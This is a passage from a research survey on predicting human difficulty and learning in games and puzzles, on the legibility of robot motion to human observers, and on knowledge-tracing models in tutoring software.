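Most of the commercial research concerns match-three puzzles, in which players clear groups of same-colored pieces within a limited number of moves while new pieces drop in at random. In 2018, Gudmundsson and colleagues at King, the maker of Candy Crush, trained a network on players' logs to predict the move a person would make on a given board, as Maia does in chess. They then had it play new levels and estimated difficulty from its results. Anghileri (2018), in a thesis supervised by Gudmundsson, modeled several groups of players separately and reduced the average error by 13 percent. King still uses a playtesting bot designed to imitate people rather than beat them, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *How King is using AI to speed up development*.

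Such networks need many logs, and they have nothing to imitate when a level introduces a new kind of puzzle. Roohi, Relas and colleagues (*Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players*, 2020) therefore trained their agents by reinforcement learning and used human data only to correct the results. The data covered 95,266 players on 168 levels of Angry Birds Dream Blast. To get a level's pass rate, they divided 1 by the number of attempts each player needed, counted players who never passed as zero, and averaged these values. The quitting rate was the share of players who tried the level and then did not play the game for at least seven days.

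They trained an agent from scratch on every level, at about 60 hours per level, and gave it four times as many moves as people get so that it would win often enough to learn. Sixteen numbers summarized its play, including how often it passed within the human move limit, how many goals it cleared and how many moves it had left. A linear regression turned these numbers into a prediction:

predicted pass rate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆ + b

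Here the x's are the sixteen numbers, and the researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b to human pass rates. On levels left out of the fitting, the predictions were off by 11 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to flag a level much harder than its designer intended, but not to guide small adjustments.

Quitting depends on who is still playing as well as on difficulty. People who give up easily have mostly left by level 150, so a hard level drives away fewer players there than it would at level 20. Roohi and colleagues simulated 2,000 players, each with a skill, a persistence and a tendency to get bored. A player passes a level when their skill, with some random variation, reaches its difficulty. Players who keep failing quit when their attempts exceed their persistence, and those who pass may still quit from boredom. Adding this simulation lowered the average error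 in predicted quitting rates from 0.87 to 0.61 percentage points. Using real pass rates instead of the agent's estimates reduced the squared error by a further 71 percent, so the agent's estimates were the model's main weakness.

Studios care about difficulty estimates more for revenue and player retention than for learning. Level 65 of Candy Crush Saga was too hard, and mobilegamer.biz's *How King defines a ‘good’ Candy Crush Saga level* reports that it earned more revenue than any other level but also drove away the most players.

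### Why an agent's best runs can predict better than its average

An agent's own pass rate can roughly rank levels by how hard people find them, but it is less useful for the hardest levels, because a pass rate of zero cannot distinguish a level that people find hard from one that they find nearly impossible. In the Angry Birds data, the agent's pass rates and the human ones had a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean the same order. But on the five levels that people found hardest, the agent passed at most 0.6 percent of the time, and on three of them it never passed.

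Training an agent more doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting how hard a level is for people. Kristensen, Valdivia and Burelli (2023), in *Estimating Player Completion Rate in Mobile Puzzle Games Using Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents with about 900,000 players of the match-three game Lily's Garden. They trained one agent on the first hundred levels, others on single target levels, and others on the hundred levels followed by the target. Agents trained on the hundred levels and then the target played best, but their results tracked human completion rates less closely than those of an agent making random moves. The researchers suspect that these agents had memorized some levels and were still learning others. The agent trained only on the hundred levels was the least proficient of the three kinds, but its results tracked human completion rates best.

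The best predictor was the number of moves within which the agent finished its best 5 percent of runs. The agent had no move limit, and Kristensen and colleagues tentatively suggest that its average largely reflected bad luck, because the random pieces sometimes made a run very long. Suppose the agent averages 60 moves on each of two levels where people are allowed 25. If its best runs take 24 moves on the first level and 40 on the second, the first is probably easier for people.

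Kristensen's group had already reported this idea when *Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players* (Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the Angry Birds levels. It held for moves left, which predicted best when computed from the top 15 percent of runs, and for goals cleared, which predicted best from the top 5 percent. The pass rate, however, predicted best when computed over all runs. That makes sense because a failed run counts as one failure however long it lasts, and almost every passable level would have a pass rate of 100 percent among the top 5 percent of runs.

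The same researchers added tree search guided by the trained agent, which looked about four moves ahead. The agent's pass rates on the five hardest levels rose to between 15 and 60 percent, so they could now be used to distinguish those levels. Together with the best-run measures, the search cut the squared error in predicted human pass rates by about a quarter.

Pass rates from different studies are not always comparable. Kristensen and colleagues divide completions by attempts, so a level that people pass on one attempt in ten scores 0.10. The Angry Birds studies instead divide 1 by each player's number of attempts and average the results. This would give the same level about 0.26 if everyone kept trying until they passed, because players who pass early raise the average. The difference is largest on hard levels, which can take 30 attempts or more in Lily's Garden, according to *Difficulty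 Modelling in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2024).

### Language models as playtesters

A general language model can play a new game from its written rules, with no training on that game. In *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers*, Xiao and Yang (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solve 529 puzzles from Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word. On average, people needed 3.97 guesses, a near-optimal solver 3.55, and the language models between 5.12 and 9.35. But when GPT-4 reasoned step by step, its results had a moderate to strong correlation with how hard people found each puzzle, while the solver's had almost none.

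The weakest language models guessed almost at random and also predicted human difficulty poorly, so playing badly does not in itself make a model a better predictor. The solver narrows down the possible words by calculations that people cannot do in their heads, so the words that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for people. Noise may also explain part of the solver's poor match with people, because Xiao and Yang ran it once per puzzle but averaged 20 runs for each language model.

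*RuleSmith* (2026) used language models to adjust a strategy game until its two sides were evenly matched. Three of the researchers then won 92 percent of their games against a small model and 80 percent against a larger one. But when people played each other, one side won 32 of 60 games, which is close to even. Models that play worse than people may therefore be good enough for comparing two sides, though with only 60 games the true win rate could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent.

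Other recent automated playtesters predict people's opinions of a game instead of their failures. *MeepleLM* (2026) describes a model that reads a board game's rulebook and writes the review a particular type of player might give. *AAAWorld* (2026) describes an agent trained to play AI-generated games and rate their quality as a percentage of a reference game's. Its ratings on test games differed from people's by 7.85 points on average. Both hard and easy games can get good reviews or high ratings.

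### Predicting the difficulty of chess puzzles

Chess puzzles allow a more exact test because Lichess has millions of them with ratings. As *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) explains, Lichess treats each puzzle as an opponent that wins whenever a user fails to solve it. The site's rating system, Glicko-2, resembles Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. A new puzzle's rating starts at 1500 and takes many attempts to move far from there.

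*FedCSIS 2025 knowledgepit.ai Competition* (Zyśko, Ślęzak and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 42 teams predicted puzzle ratings from the starting position and the solution. Recruited players had attempted each of the more than 2,200 test puzzles at least ten times. Every team also received Maia-2's estimates of how likely players at various ratings were to solve each puzzle.

The winning entry, *Estimating the Difficulty of Chess Puzzles* (Björkqvist, 2025), retrained Maia-2 on about 4.1 million puzzles to output a rating instead of a move. Decision trees then combined that rating with the predictions of other chess programs and simple features, such as whether the right move is a capture. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 229 rating points. Under the Elo formula, if a player's predicted chance of solving a puzzle is 50 percent, an error of that size means the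 true chance is 21 or 79 percent.

On a separate test of 50,000 Lichess puzzles, the typical error was 188 points. It rose to 229 with only engine calculations and hand-made features, without the retrained Maia-2, a network that had learned how people choose moves. In the contest, errors were largest for very easy and very hard puzzles.

Part of the contest score reflects how puzzles get their ratings. The ratings of puzzles with few attempts stay too close to 1500, so Björkqvist pulled all the predictions toward 1600 before submitting them. This brings the predictions closer to the recorded ratings but doesn't make them better estimates of how hard the puzzles are.

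A puzzle of the right difficulty can still teach poorly. In *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), eight titled and expert players rated the overall quality of puzzles separately from their difficulty. Their ratings are expert opinions about teaching value and don't measure what anyone learned.

### The p(1 − p) rule and a coin toss

AI researchers have to choose levels too, when they train agents on generated ones. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, score a level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current success rate:

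| p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 |

They call this score learnability, although computing it doesn't involve measuring learning. One justification is that p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is how much the agent can still improve. Their method tries the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and mixes them with random levels for training. In navigation and maze tasks, agents trained this way did better on their own worst levels than agents trained by rival methods did on theirs. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also selects levels this way.

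The Elo formula shows both the appeal of the rule and what is missing from it. If a level counts as an opponent and practice raises the player's rating by a small amount Δr, then the success rate rises by about

Δp ≈ (ln 10 / 400) × p(1 − p) × Δr.

An improvement of 50 rating points adds about 7 percentage points to p at p = 0.5 and about 1.4 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. But p(1 − p) only determines how much a given improvement changes p. The rule doesn't estimate Δr, the amount the player improves by practicing on this level.

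Suppose a level has two identical doors, and the game randomly picks which one leads to the exit on each attempt. People succeed half the time, so the level's p(1 − p) score is 0.25, the highest possible value, yet even after a thousand attempts they have learned nothing and do no better. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) interprets p(1 − p) as the variance of the outcome, and this variance can come from randomness in the game as well as from the player. Rutherford and colleagues accordingly limit their method to games without randomness that end in a win or a loss, which excludes match-three puzzles.

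The rule also fails for levels that people almost never pass but could easily be taught to pass. For example, the network task of Brinkmann and colleagues would score only about 0.002.

### Measuring the change in p

The repair is to measure p before and after practice and score the difference. Some invented levels show how the two scores diverge:

| Level | p before | p after | p(1 − p) before | Change in p |
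|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random doors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Maze that rewards planning | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Puzzle with one reusable trick | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0475 | 0.55 |
| Level already mastered | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.0475 | 0.01 |

To turn this score into the learning gain, researchers have to test people on new levels of the same kind and subtract the change in a control group.

Measuring a change in success rate takes many attempts. With 100 attempts before practice and 100 after, at a success rate near one half, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), or about 7 percentage points. If a researcher ranked a thousand levels that teach nothing by their measured change, the top one would appear to raise the success rate by more than 20 points by chance. The top-ranked levels therefore need to be measured again with new attempts.

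Letting an AI agent do the practicing would be cheaper, but agents and people improve at different speeds. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared them in repeated games against simple programmed opponents. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 reached a nearly optimal win rate sooner than people did, although people eventually reached a similar one. Another model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as it played. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), 21 to 30 college students and a range of AI agents play the same unfamiliar games repeatedly. It compares the agents with only the one, three or five highest-scoring students in each game, so it is a poor guide to how fast a typical player improves.

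In Roohi and colleagues' model, each failed attempt at a level raises the simulated player's skill on it by a fixed amount, as a simple form of practice. Removing this feature increased the squared error in predicted pass rates from 0.023 to 0.032, more than removing boredom, persistence or random variation did. But the amount is the same for every level, so a failure at the random doors raises skill as much as a failure in the maze. Estimating a separate amount for each level would require records of how the same people did on later levels of the same kind.

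## Modeling what an observer infers from a robot's movement

Maia and the playtesting agents stand in for a player, whereas an observer has to work out what a machine is trying to do. The most developed models of such observers come from robotics, because a person clearing a table alongside a robot needs to know early which cup it is reaching for.

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) contrast legibility with predictability. They call a movement predictable if it matches the path expected by an observer who already knows the goal. The two can conflict. A hand that goes straight for one of two neighboring cups moves as expected, but for much of the way an observer who doesn't know the goal can't tell which cup it is reaching for. A wide swing makes the goal legible but looks odd to an observer who already knows it.

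### From expected efficiency to a probability for each goal

The observer model starts from an idea in psychology called the principle of rational action, which is that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, express this expectation as a cost C, such as the length of a path. The cheapest path is the most predictable one:

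predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

Each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less expected.

Legibility requires the reverse inference, from path to goal, which the model makes using Bayes's rule. Suppose the robot started at S and has reached Q. The probability that its goal is G is proportional to the prior P(G) times the probability that a robot heading for G would begin with the observed path. To compute this second probability, the model weights every route from S to G by exp(−C), then divides the weight of the routes that begin with the observed path by the total weight.

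Adding up every possible way of finishing the movement is impractical. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore use only the cheapest way, which gives the right answer up to a constant factor if the cost function is roughly quadratic. With V_G(Q) for the cheapest cost of getting from Q to G, the result is

P(G | path from S to Q) = (1/Z) × exp(−C(path from S to Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

where Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The formula compares the cost of reaching G by way of the observed path with the cheapest cost from the start. The difference is the size of the detour, and the observer favors the goal for which the detour is smallest.

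Suppose two cups are equally likely goals at first, and the least effort needed to reach either is 10 units. A robot on the direct path has used 5 units and needs another 5.0 to reach the true goal or 5.4 to reach the other cup. The detours, meaning the effort beyond 10 units, are 0 and 0.4, so the true goal has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60. On a curved path, the robot has used 5.5 units and needs another 5.0 or 6.5. The detours are 0.5 and 2.0, so the probability rises to 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82.

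The curve has a total cost of 10.5 units, 5 percent more than the direct path's 10. It is also less predictable, because an observer who knew the goal would consider it only exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, times as likely as the direct path.

To score a whole movement, the model averages the probability of the true goal G* over time and gives early moments more weight:

legibility(path) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, for example with f(t) = T − t

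T is the duration of the movement. Suppose a movement lasts four seconds, and the probability of the true goal is 0.50, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.95 at seconds 0, 1, 2 and 3. The weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the score is about 0.63. If the probability stays at 0.50 through second 2 and jumps to 0.95 at second 3, the score is about 0.55.

### What people expected of a robot arm

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human actor, each reaching for one of two neighboring objects along a direct or a curved path. Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it.

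The direct paths matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on average, while the curved paths revealed the goal sooner. On a score that gave zero for a wrong answer and more points for an earlier correct one, the curved paths averaged 6.75 and the direct paths averaged 5.73. Random guessing would earn 2.5. Both results agree with the model, but the choice of path explained only about 2 percent of the variation in people's answers in each case.

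HERB was an exception, because people did not find its direct path more predictable than its curved one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One expected the large hand to go around the other object to avoid knocking it over, another expected a grasp from above, and a third thought HERB would push against the other object for support. They may all have expected efficiency, but they disagreed about what is efficient for a robot with that body. The model needs one cost function, and a wrong one gives wrong probabilities even for an observer who reasons exactly as the formula assumes.

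### Movements that seem to have no goal on the list

The model also assumes that the observer has a fixed list of possible goals. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out of the comparison. However strange the path becomes, the probabilities of the two cups still add up to 1. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that with two goals and their usual cost function, a planner can keep raising the legibility score by making the path swing out further and further.

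The model stops matching what people infer when a path's cost gets too high, so *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limits the cost of the whole path and calls this limit a trust region. To choose the limit, the researchers showed each participant one of seven paths, either the direct one or one of six with limits that doubled from 10 to 320, and analyzed 297 responses. Legibility rose up to a limit of 40 and then stopped rising. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those shown the path with a limit of 320 were less confident about the goal than those shown the path with a limit of 40, and more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither object.

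One remedy is to add "something else" to the list. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) uses such an option, representing random behavior, to measure whether an agent appears to have any purpose. In the cups example, suppose the extra option is as likely as either cup beforehand and gives every path a relative likelihood of 0.2, where a path with no detour has a likelihood of 1. The last row adds a wildly exaggerated path.

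| Path | Cost so far | Remaining cost (true goal / other cup) | P(true goal), two options | P(true goal), three options | P(something else) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 5.0 / 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Curved | 5.5 | 5.0 / 6.5 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Exaggerated | 8 | 5.0 / 9.0 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Adding a third option changes the exaggerated path from the best of the three paths to the worst. A planner whose model lacks that option will still choose the exaggerated path unless something like the trust region prevents it. The value of 0.2 is invented, and researchers would have to estimate it from people's answers.

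### People who correct a robot or walk toward it

Watching a video is an easy task with no consequences. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015), a thesis on the same methods, reports that predictable and legible movement also improved performance on a physical task that people shared with a robot, and raised their trust and comfort. Two recent studies in which people had to act on what they inferred had more mixed results.

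In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that placed colored shapes into matching holes. Participants could grab the arm and guide it whenever they chose. The arm headed for the right hole in either 25 or 75 percent of the 64 trials, and it moved predictably, legibly or deceptively, making six conditions of ten people each. The researchers expected legible movement to bring earlier corrections and better judgments about when to correct, but they found no evidence of either.

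How people corrected the robot depended on its competence. They failed to correct 11.3 percent of the incompetent robot's errors but 2.8 percent of the competent robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections in 9.8 percent of the competent robot's successful trials, compared with 2.0 percent of the incompetent robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

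With ten people per condition, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of legibility. The timing of the corrections also suggests that people waited too long for an early hint to be of much use, since by then either kind of path has nearly reached its goal. People who corrected the competent robot did so with an average of 16 percent of the path left when it moved legibly and 14 percent when it moved predictably. With the incompetent robot, about 4 percent was left in both cases.

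In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a two-meter-wide hallway while a robot came toward them. Each person walked with the robot running each of five controllers. One made the robot's destination legible, three signaled which side it would pass on, and one only avoided collisions. A second group of 45 did the task with three of the controllers while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone.

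The researchers measured the time from when the two were on course to pass each other comfortably to when they came closest. A longer time means they settled earlier on which side to pass.

| What the robot signaled | Attentive walkers | Distracted walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 s | – |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 0.81 s |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 s | – |
| A passing side that adapted to the walker's path | 1.16 s | 1.78 s |
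| The passing side emerging from both their movements | 1.63 s | 2.35 s |

Signaling the destination did not help because the robot was obviously going to the far end of the hallway, and the direct path there was already the most legible one. Walkers needed to know which side to take. The formula works for either question, but the researcher has to know which one the observer is asking. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), for example, a robot that assists a user has no goal of its own, so its movement has to reveal its estimate of the user's goal.

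The controller that chose a side at random gives the clearest evidence for signaling, because it neither followed a social convention nor adapted to the walker. The two adaptive controllers also did more to get out of the walker's way, so part of their advantage may come from yielding rather than signaling. Attentive walkers rated the adaptive controllers as more competent than the others, but when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was trying to go, they gave similar answers for all the controllers. Goyal and colleagues turned to the timing measure only after that question had shown no effect.

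Among distracted walkers, the differences in ratings disappeared but the differences in timing remained. A direct test showed no evidence that distraction changed the effect of any controller, so the disappearance of the rating differences may be partly due to chance. Distracted people also walked more slowly, which alone would lengthen the times in the right-hand column.

The observer model can represent distraction by dividing all the costs by a number, λ, before comparing them. At λ = 1, the curve toward the cup gives the true goal a probability of 0.82, as before. At λ = 3, it gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.62, so a distracted observer learns about as much about the goal from the curve as an attentive one learns from the direct path. As λ grows, the probabilities approach an even split. Goyal and colleagues leave the effects of different λ values to future work, so we don't yet know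 which value describes a person answering questions on a phone.

### Planning for several observers

A robot in a warehouse or a restaurant may have several people watching it, each with a different view. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, give each observer a region they can see and a motive M between −1 and 1. A positive motive means the robot should inform that observer, and a negative one means it should keep its goal hidden. The planner looks for the path that maximizes

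Σ M × legibility (over observers with M ≥ 0) + Σ |M| × (1 − legibility) (over observers with M < 0)

where each legibility score counts only the part of the path that the observer can see. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) traces the idea of planning for cooperative and hostile observers at once to work by Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati in 2020.

An observer's limited view changes which path is most legible. In one simulation, the most legible path for an observer who sees everything went outside the view of a more limited observer and scored 0.333 for that observer. A straight line scored 0.440, and a path planned for the limited view scored 0.452. In another simulation, a friendly and a hostile observer had overlapping views, and a straight line scored 0.438 for both. A planned path that went around the hostile observer's region scored 0.540 for the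 friendly observer and zero for the hostile one. The zero is partly a convention, since an observer who sees nothing can still guess.

When one observer's view lies entirely inside the other's, the planner has to compromise. When the friendly observer had a motive of 1 and the hostile one −0.25, the friendly observer's score was 0.431 on a straight line and 0.390 on the planner's path. All of these observers were simulated with the formula, so the results show that the planner can satisfy the model, but they don't show how people would respond. With too many rounds of optimization, the planner also produced increasingly extreme paths, like the one in the last row of the table with the cups.

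Lepers and colleagues study a related case in which a single observer gets only partial information and the goal may change along the way. Their observer assigns a probability to every possible state of the robot and its surroundings, and updates these probabilities after each observation. The robot has access to what the observer has seen, so it can choose a route that brings it into view at a useful moment.

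### Fitting the observer to data

Many recent systems learn how to move from examples but still judge legibility by a fixed formula. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to produce paths at any requested level between highly ambiguous and highly legible. The observer model uses only the robot's current distance to each goal, and the system was tested only in simulation, without human participants. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) avoids needless detours by exaggerating the robot's motion only when another goal lies inside an ellipse around its route. It measures legibility by the robot's distance from the wrong goal, with more weight on early moments.

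The alternative is to learn the observer. Shi and colleagues point to earlier models trained on examples to predict which goal people infer. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, keep the definitions of predictability and legibility but drop the assumption that observer and robot share a cost function. They propose collecting the movements that people would choose themselves for a known goal, and combining these with records of when people step in to correct the robot:

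P(path | goal) ∝ P_demonstrations(path | goal) × P(no intervention | path, goal)

If two paths are equally common in the demonstrations, but people let the first continue 90 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the first counts as three times as expected. Weighting paths this way could have helped with HERB, where five people each had a different idea of a sensible reach.

Wang and colleagues' results give reason for caution about the second factor. People let more errors pass when the robot was incompetent, so a model fitted to their interventions would treat some of those errors as expected and some of the competent robot's correct movements as surprising. The records would have to include how well the robot had been doing. Pagliarani and colleagues themselves advise testing such estimates on new conditions and comparing them with what people report.

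### Inferring a goal and learning from it

Watching the curve raises the observer's probability for the true goal from 0.50 to 0.82. When the robot reaches for the next cup, the model starts again at 0.50. The list of goals, the cost function and the formula do not change between movements, so the model acquires no lasting skill and is no quicker on the thousandth movement than on the first. The experiments often exclude learning as well. In the trust-region study, Dragan and Srinivasa showed each person a single path so that earlier paths would not influence the answer.

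People change with exposure. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. Dragan and Srinivasa mention preliminary results in which familiarity with a robot's way of moving helped people, though much less when the movement was unnatural. Yammanuru and colleagues expect that an observer who repeatedly sees the same deceptive movement will eventually recognize it.

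To predict such changes, a model would have to revise its cost function after each movement, as a person does after noticing that HERB always reaches from the right. Researchers could then compare the model's predictions with how much people actually learn. One group would watch twenty of the robot's movements while a control group watched a different robot, and the learning gain would be how much sooner the first group inferred the goals of new movements.

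## Knowledge tracing as a forecast of what a learner will acquire

Tutoring software records each learner's answers to a series of exercises on the same skill, data that chess sites and robot experiments mostly lack. Knowledge tracing uses these records to estimate which skills a learner has mastered and how they will answer next. Unlike Maia, a tracing model predicts that the learner will improve with practice and estimates by how much.

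Knowledge tracing comes from a tutor that taught college students to write short programs in Lisp. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes how it works. The tutor divides programming into several hundred rules, such as one for choosing the function that returns the first element of a list. Each rule is a knowledge component, one small skill or fact that a learner either has or lacks. After every step a student takes, the tutor updates the probability that the student has learned the rule involved. It keeps setting exercises until that probability reaches 0.95 for every rule in the current section.

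### Four numbers for each skill

Researchers call this model Bayesian knowledge tracing and usually cite Corbett and Anderson's *Knowledge tracing* (1994) for it. It has four parameters for each skill:

| Parameter | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial mastery, L₀ | chance that a learner has the skill before the first exercise | 0.30 |
| Learning, T | chance that a learner who lacks the skill acquires it during one exercise | 0.15 |
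| Guess, g | chance of a correct answer without the skill | 0.20 |
| Slip, s | chance of a wrong answer despite having the skill | 0.10 |

Let L be the current probability of mastery. Bayes's rule first revises it in the light of the answer:

after a correct answer: L′ = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

after a wrong answer: L′ = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)]

A learning step then allows for the chance that the exercise itself taught the skill, and the result gives the chance that the next answer will be correct:

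L_next = L′ + (1 − L′)T

P(next answer correct) = L_next(1 − s) + (1 − L_next)g

With the example values, a correct first answer raises mastery from 0.30 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. The learning step adds 0.34 × 0.15, which brings it to about 0.71, and the chance of a correct second answer is about 0.70. A wrong first answer lowers mastery to 0.05, the learning step raises it to 0.19, and the chance of a correct second answer is 0.34. Three correct answers in a row raise mastery above the 0.95 threshold.

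The chance of a correct first answer is 0.41. Averaged over both outcomes, the estimate of mastery after the answer is 0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.05, which is 0.30 again. Answers show who has the skill, but on average they do not raise the estimate. All of the expected improvement comes from T, so the claim that people can learn from the exercises depends on that parameter.

The model also applies T after every exercise, whatever the learner did, so its forecast is only as reliable as the evidence for T. Under these values, the mastery estimate for someone who gets every answer wrong still settles at 0.17, because T adds a chance of learning after each failure.

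### Scoring two lessons by their learning probability

Suppose an AI system has written two lessons on the same skill, each with ten exercises. At each exercise, a learner who lacks the skill acquires it with probability T, which is 0.15 for lesson A and 0.05 for lesson B. A researcher can simulate a thousand learners taking each lesson. The program first draws whether each learner already has the skill, which has probability L₀. At each exercise, it draws a right or wrong answer using the guess or slip probability, and uses T to draw whether a learner who lacks the skill acquires it. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) provides software that runs such simulations and fits the model to real answers. For a single skill, the expected share of learners who have it after n exercises can also be calculated directly as 1 − (1 − L₀)(1 − T)ⁿ.

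| | Lesson A | Lesson B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning probability T | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Share with the skill after ten exercises | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Expected score on a new exercise, before | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Expected score on a new exercise, after | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Exercises needed for 95 percent to have the skill | 17 | 52 |

If a control group would not have improved at all, the predicted learning gains are 0.39 and 0.20. In general,

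predicted gain = (1 − s − g) × (1 − L₀) × [1 − (1 − T)ⁿ].

For the level with two random doors, s and g are both 0.5, so the predicted gain is zero. The formula also gives a low score to skills that most people already have, because 1 − L₀ is small. Simulation is needed when exercises mix several skills, or when a tutor chooses each exercise based on the last answer.

The most direct way to estimate T is to assign lessons to people at random and fit separate parameters for each group. Pradhan and colleagues' software does this and reports how uncertain each value is. They cite a 2008 analysis by Beck and colleagues of a reading tutor, in which help raised the learning probability and also affected guessing. It is important to separate the effects on learning and guessing because a hint can produce more correct answers right away without teaching anything that lasts.

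Corbett and Anderson compared their forecasts with the work of 25 students, who completed 40 required exercises and an average of 23 extra ones. Across 203 programming steps, predicted and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.71. On the quiz at the end, though, students who had needed more exercises scored lower (a correlation of −0.44). If every student had mastered every rule, the number of exercises they needed should not have been related to their scores.

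The model predicted practice better than it predicted the test afterward, which matters because a learning gain depends on the test. This may be because the test used a different programming environment, or because the model had the same parameters for every student. Students may also have learned narrower rules than the tutor assumed. For example, everyday knowledge of lists is enough for the early exercises but fails once a list contains other lists.

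### Neural networks that predict the next answer

Bayesian tracing models each skill separately. Deep knowledge tracing, which Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses one recurrent neural network for all skills. The network processes a learner's answers one at a time and carries forward a list of numbers that summarizes the whole history, so practice on fractions can affect the prediction for a question on ratios. Attention-based models such as SAKT and AKT use the earlier answers directly and weight each one by its relevance to the next question. AKT also gives more weight to recent answers.

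All of these networks output the probability that the student will answer the next question correctly. They have no learning probability that a researcher could compare between lessons. A researcher could still simulate answers to a lesson and check how the predictions for a set of test questions change, but the changes can be erratic. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, point out that deep knowledge tracing sometimes predicts lower mastery after a correct answer. In the Bayesian model, a correct answer always raises the estimated probability that the learner has the skill, as long as people with the skill answer correctly more often than people without it.

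The usual score for a tracing model is AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model gave 0.8 and 0.6 to two answers that turned out correct, and 0.7 and 0.3 to two that turned out wrong. It ranked three of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer properly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the ranking, so halving every probability would halve the predicted gain from a lesson but leave AUC unchanged.

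Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing*, ran many of these networks on three sets of mathematics exercises. The table shows four of the networks, including simpleKT, a deliberately simple attention model.

| Model | NIPS Task 3/4 | Algebra 2005 | ASSIST2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.766 | 0.809 | 0.727 |
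| SAKT | 0.748 | 0.787 | 0.711 |
| AKT | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.726 |
| simpleKT | 0.801 | 0.815 | 0.723 |

Attention does not always improve predictions, since SAKT does worse than the older recurrent network on all three datasets. The Bayesian model usually does worse than deep knowledge tracing. In *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026) measured 0.627 for the Bayesian model and 0.697 for the deep one on another dataset, ASSISTments-2017. Pradhan and colleagues note that the gap narrows on several datasets if the Bayesian model allows forgetting.

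As with chess moves, nobody knows how high these scores could get. Jiang and colleagues therefore examined where the remaining errors occur. They used a simple reference model to estimate each student's chance of success from past questions and answers, and sorted the predictions into five bands by uncertainty. The most uncertain band, with estimated chances between about 24 and 76 percent, contained 74.8 percent of the predictions in NIPS Task 3/4 and 55.6 percent in Algebra 2005.

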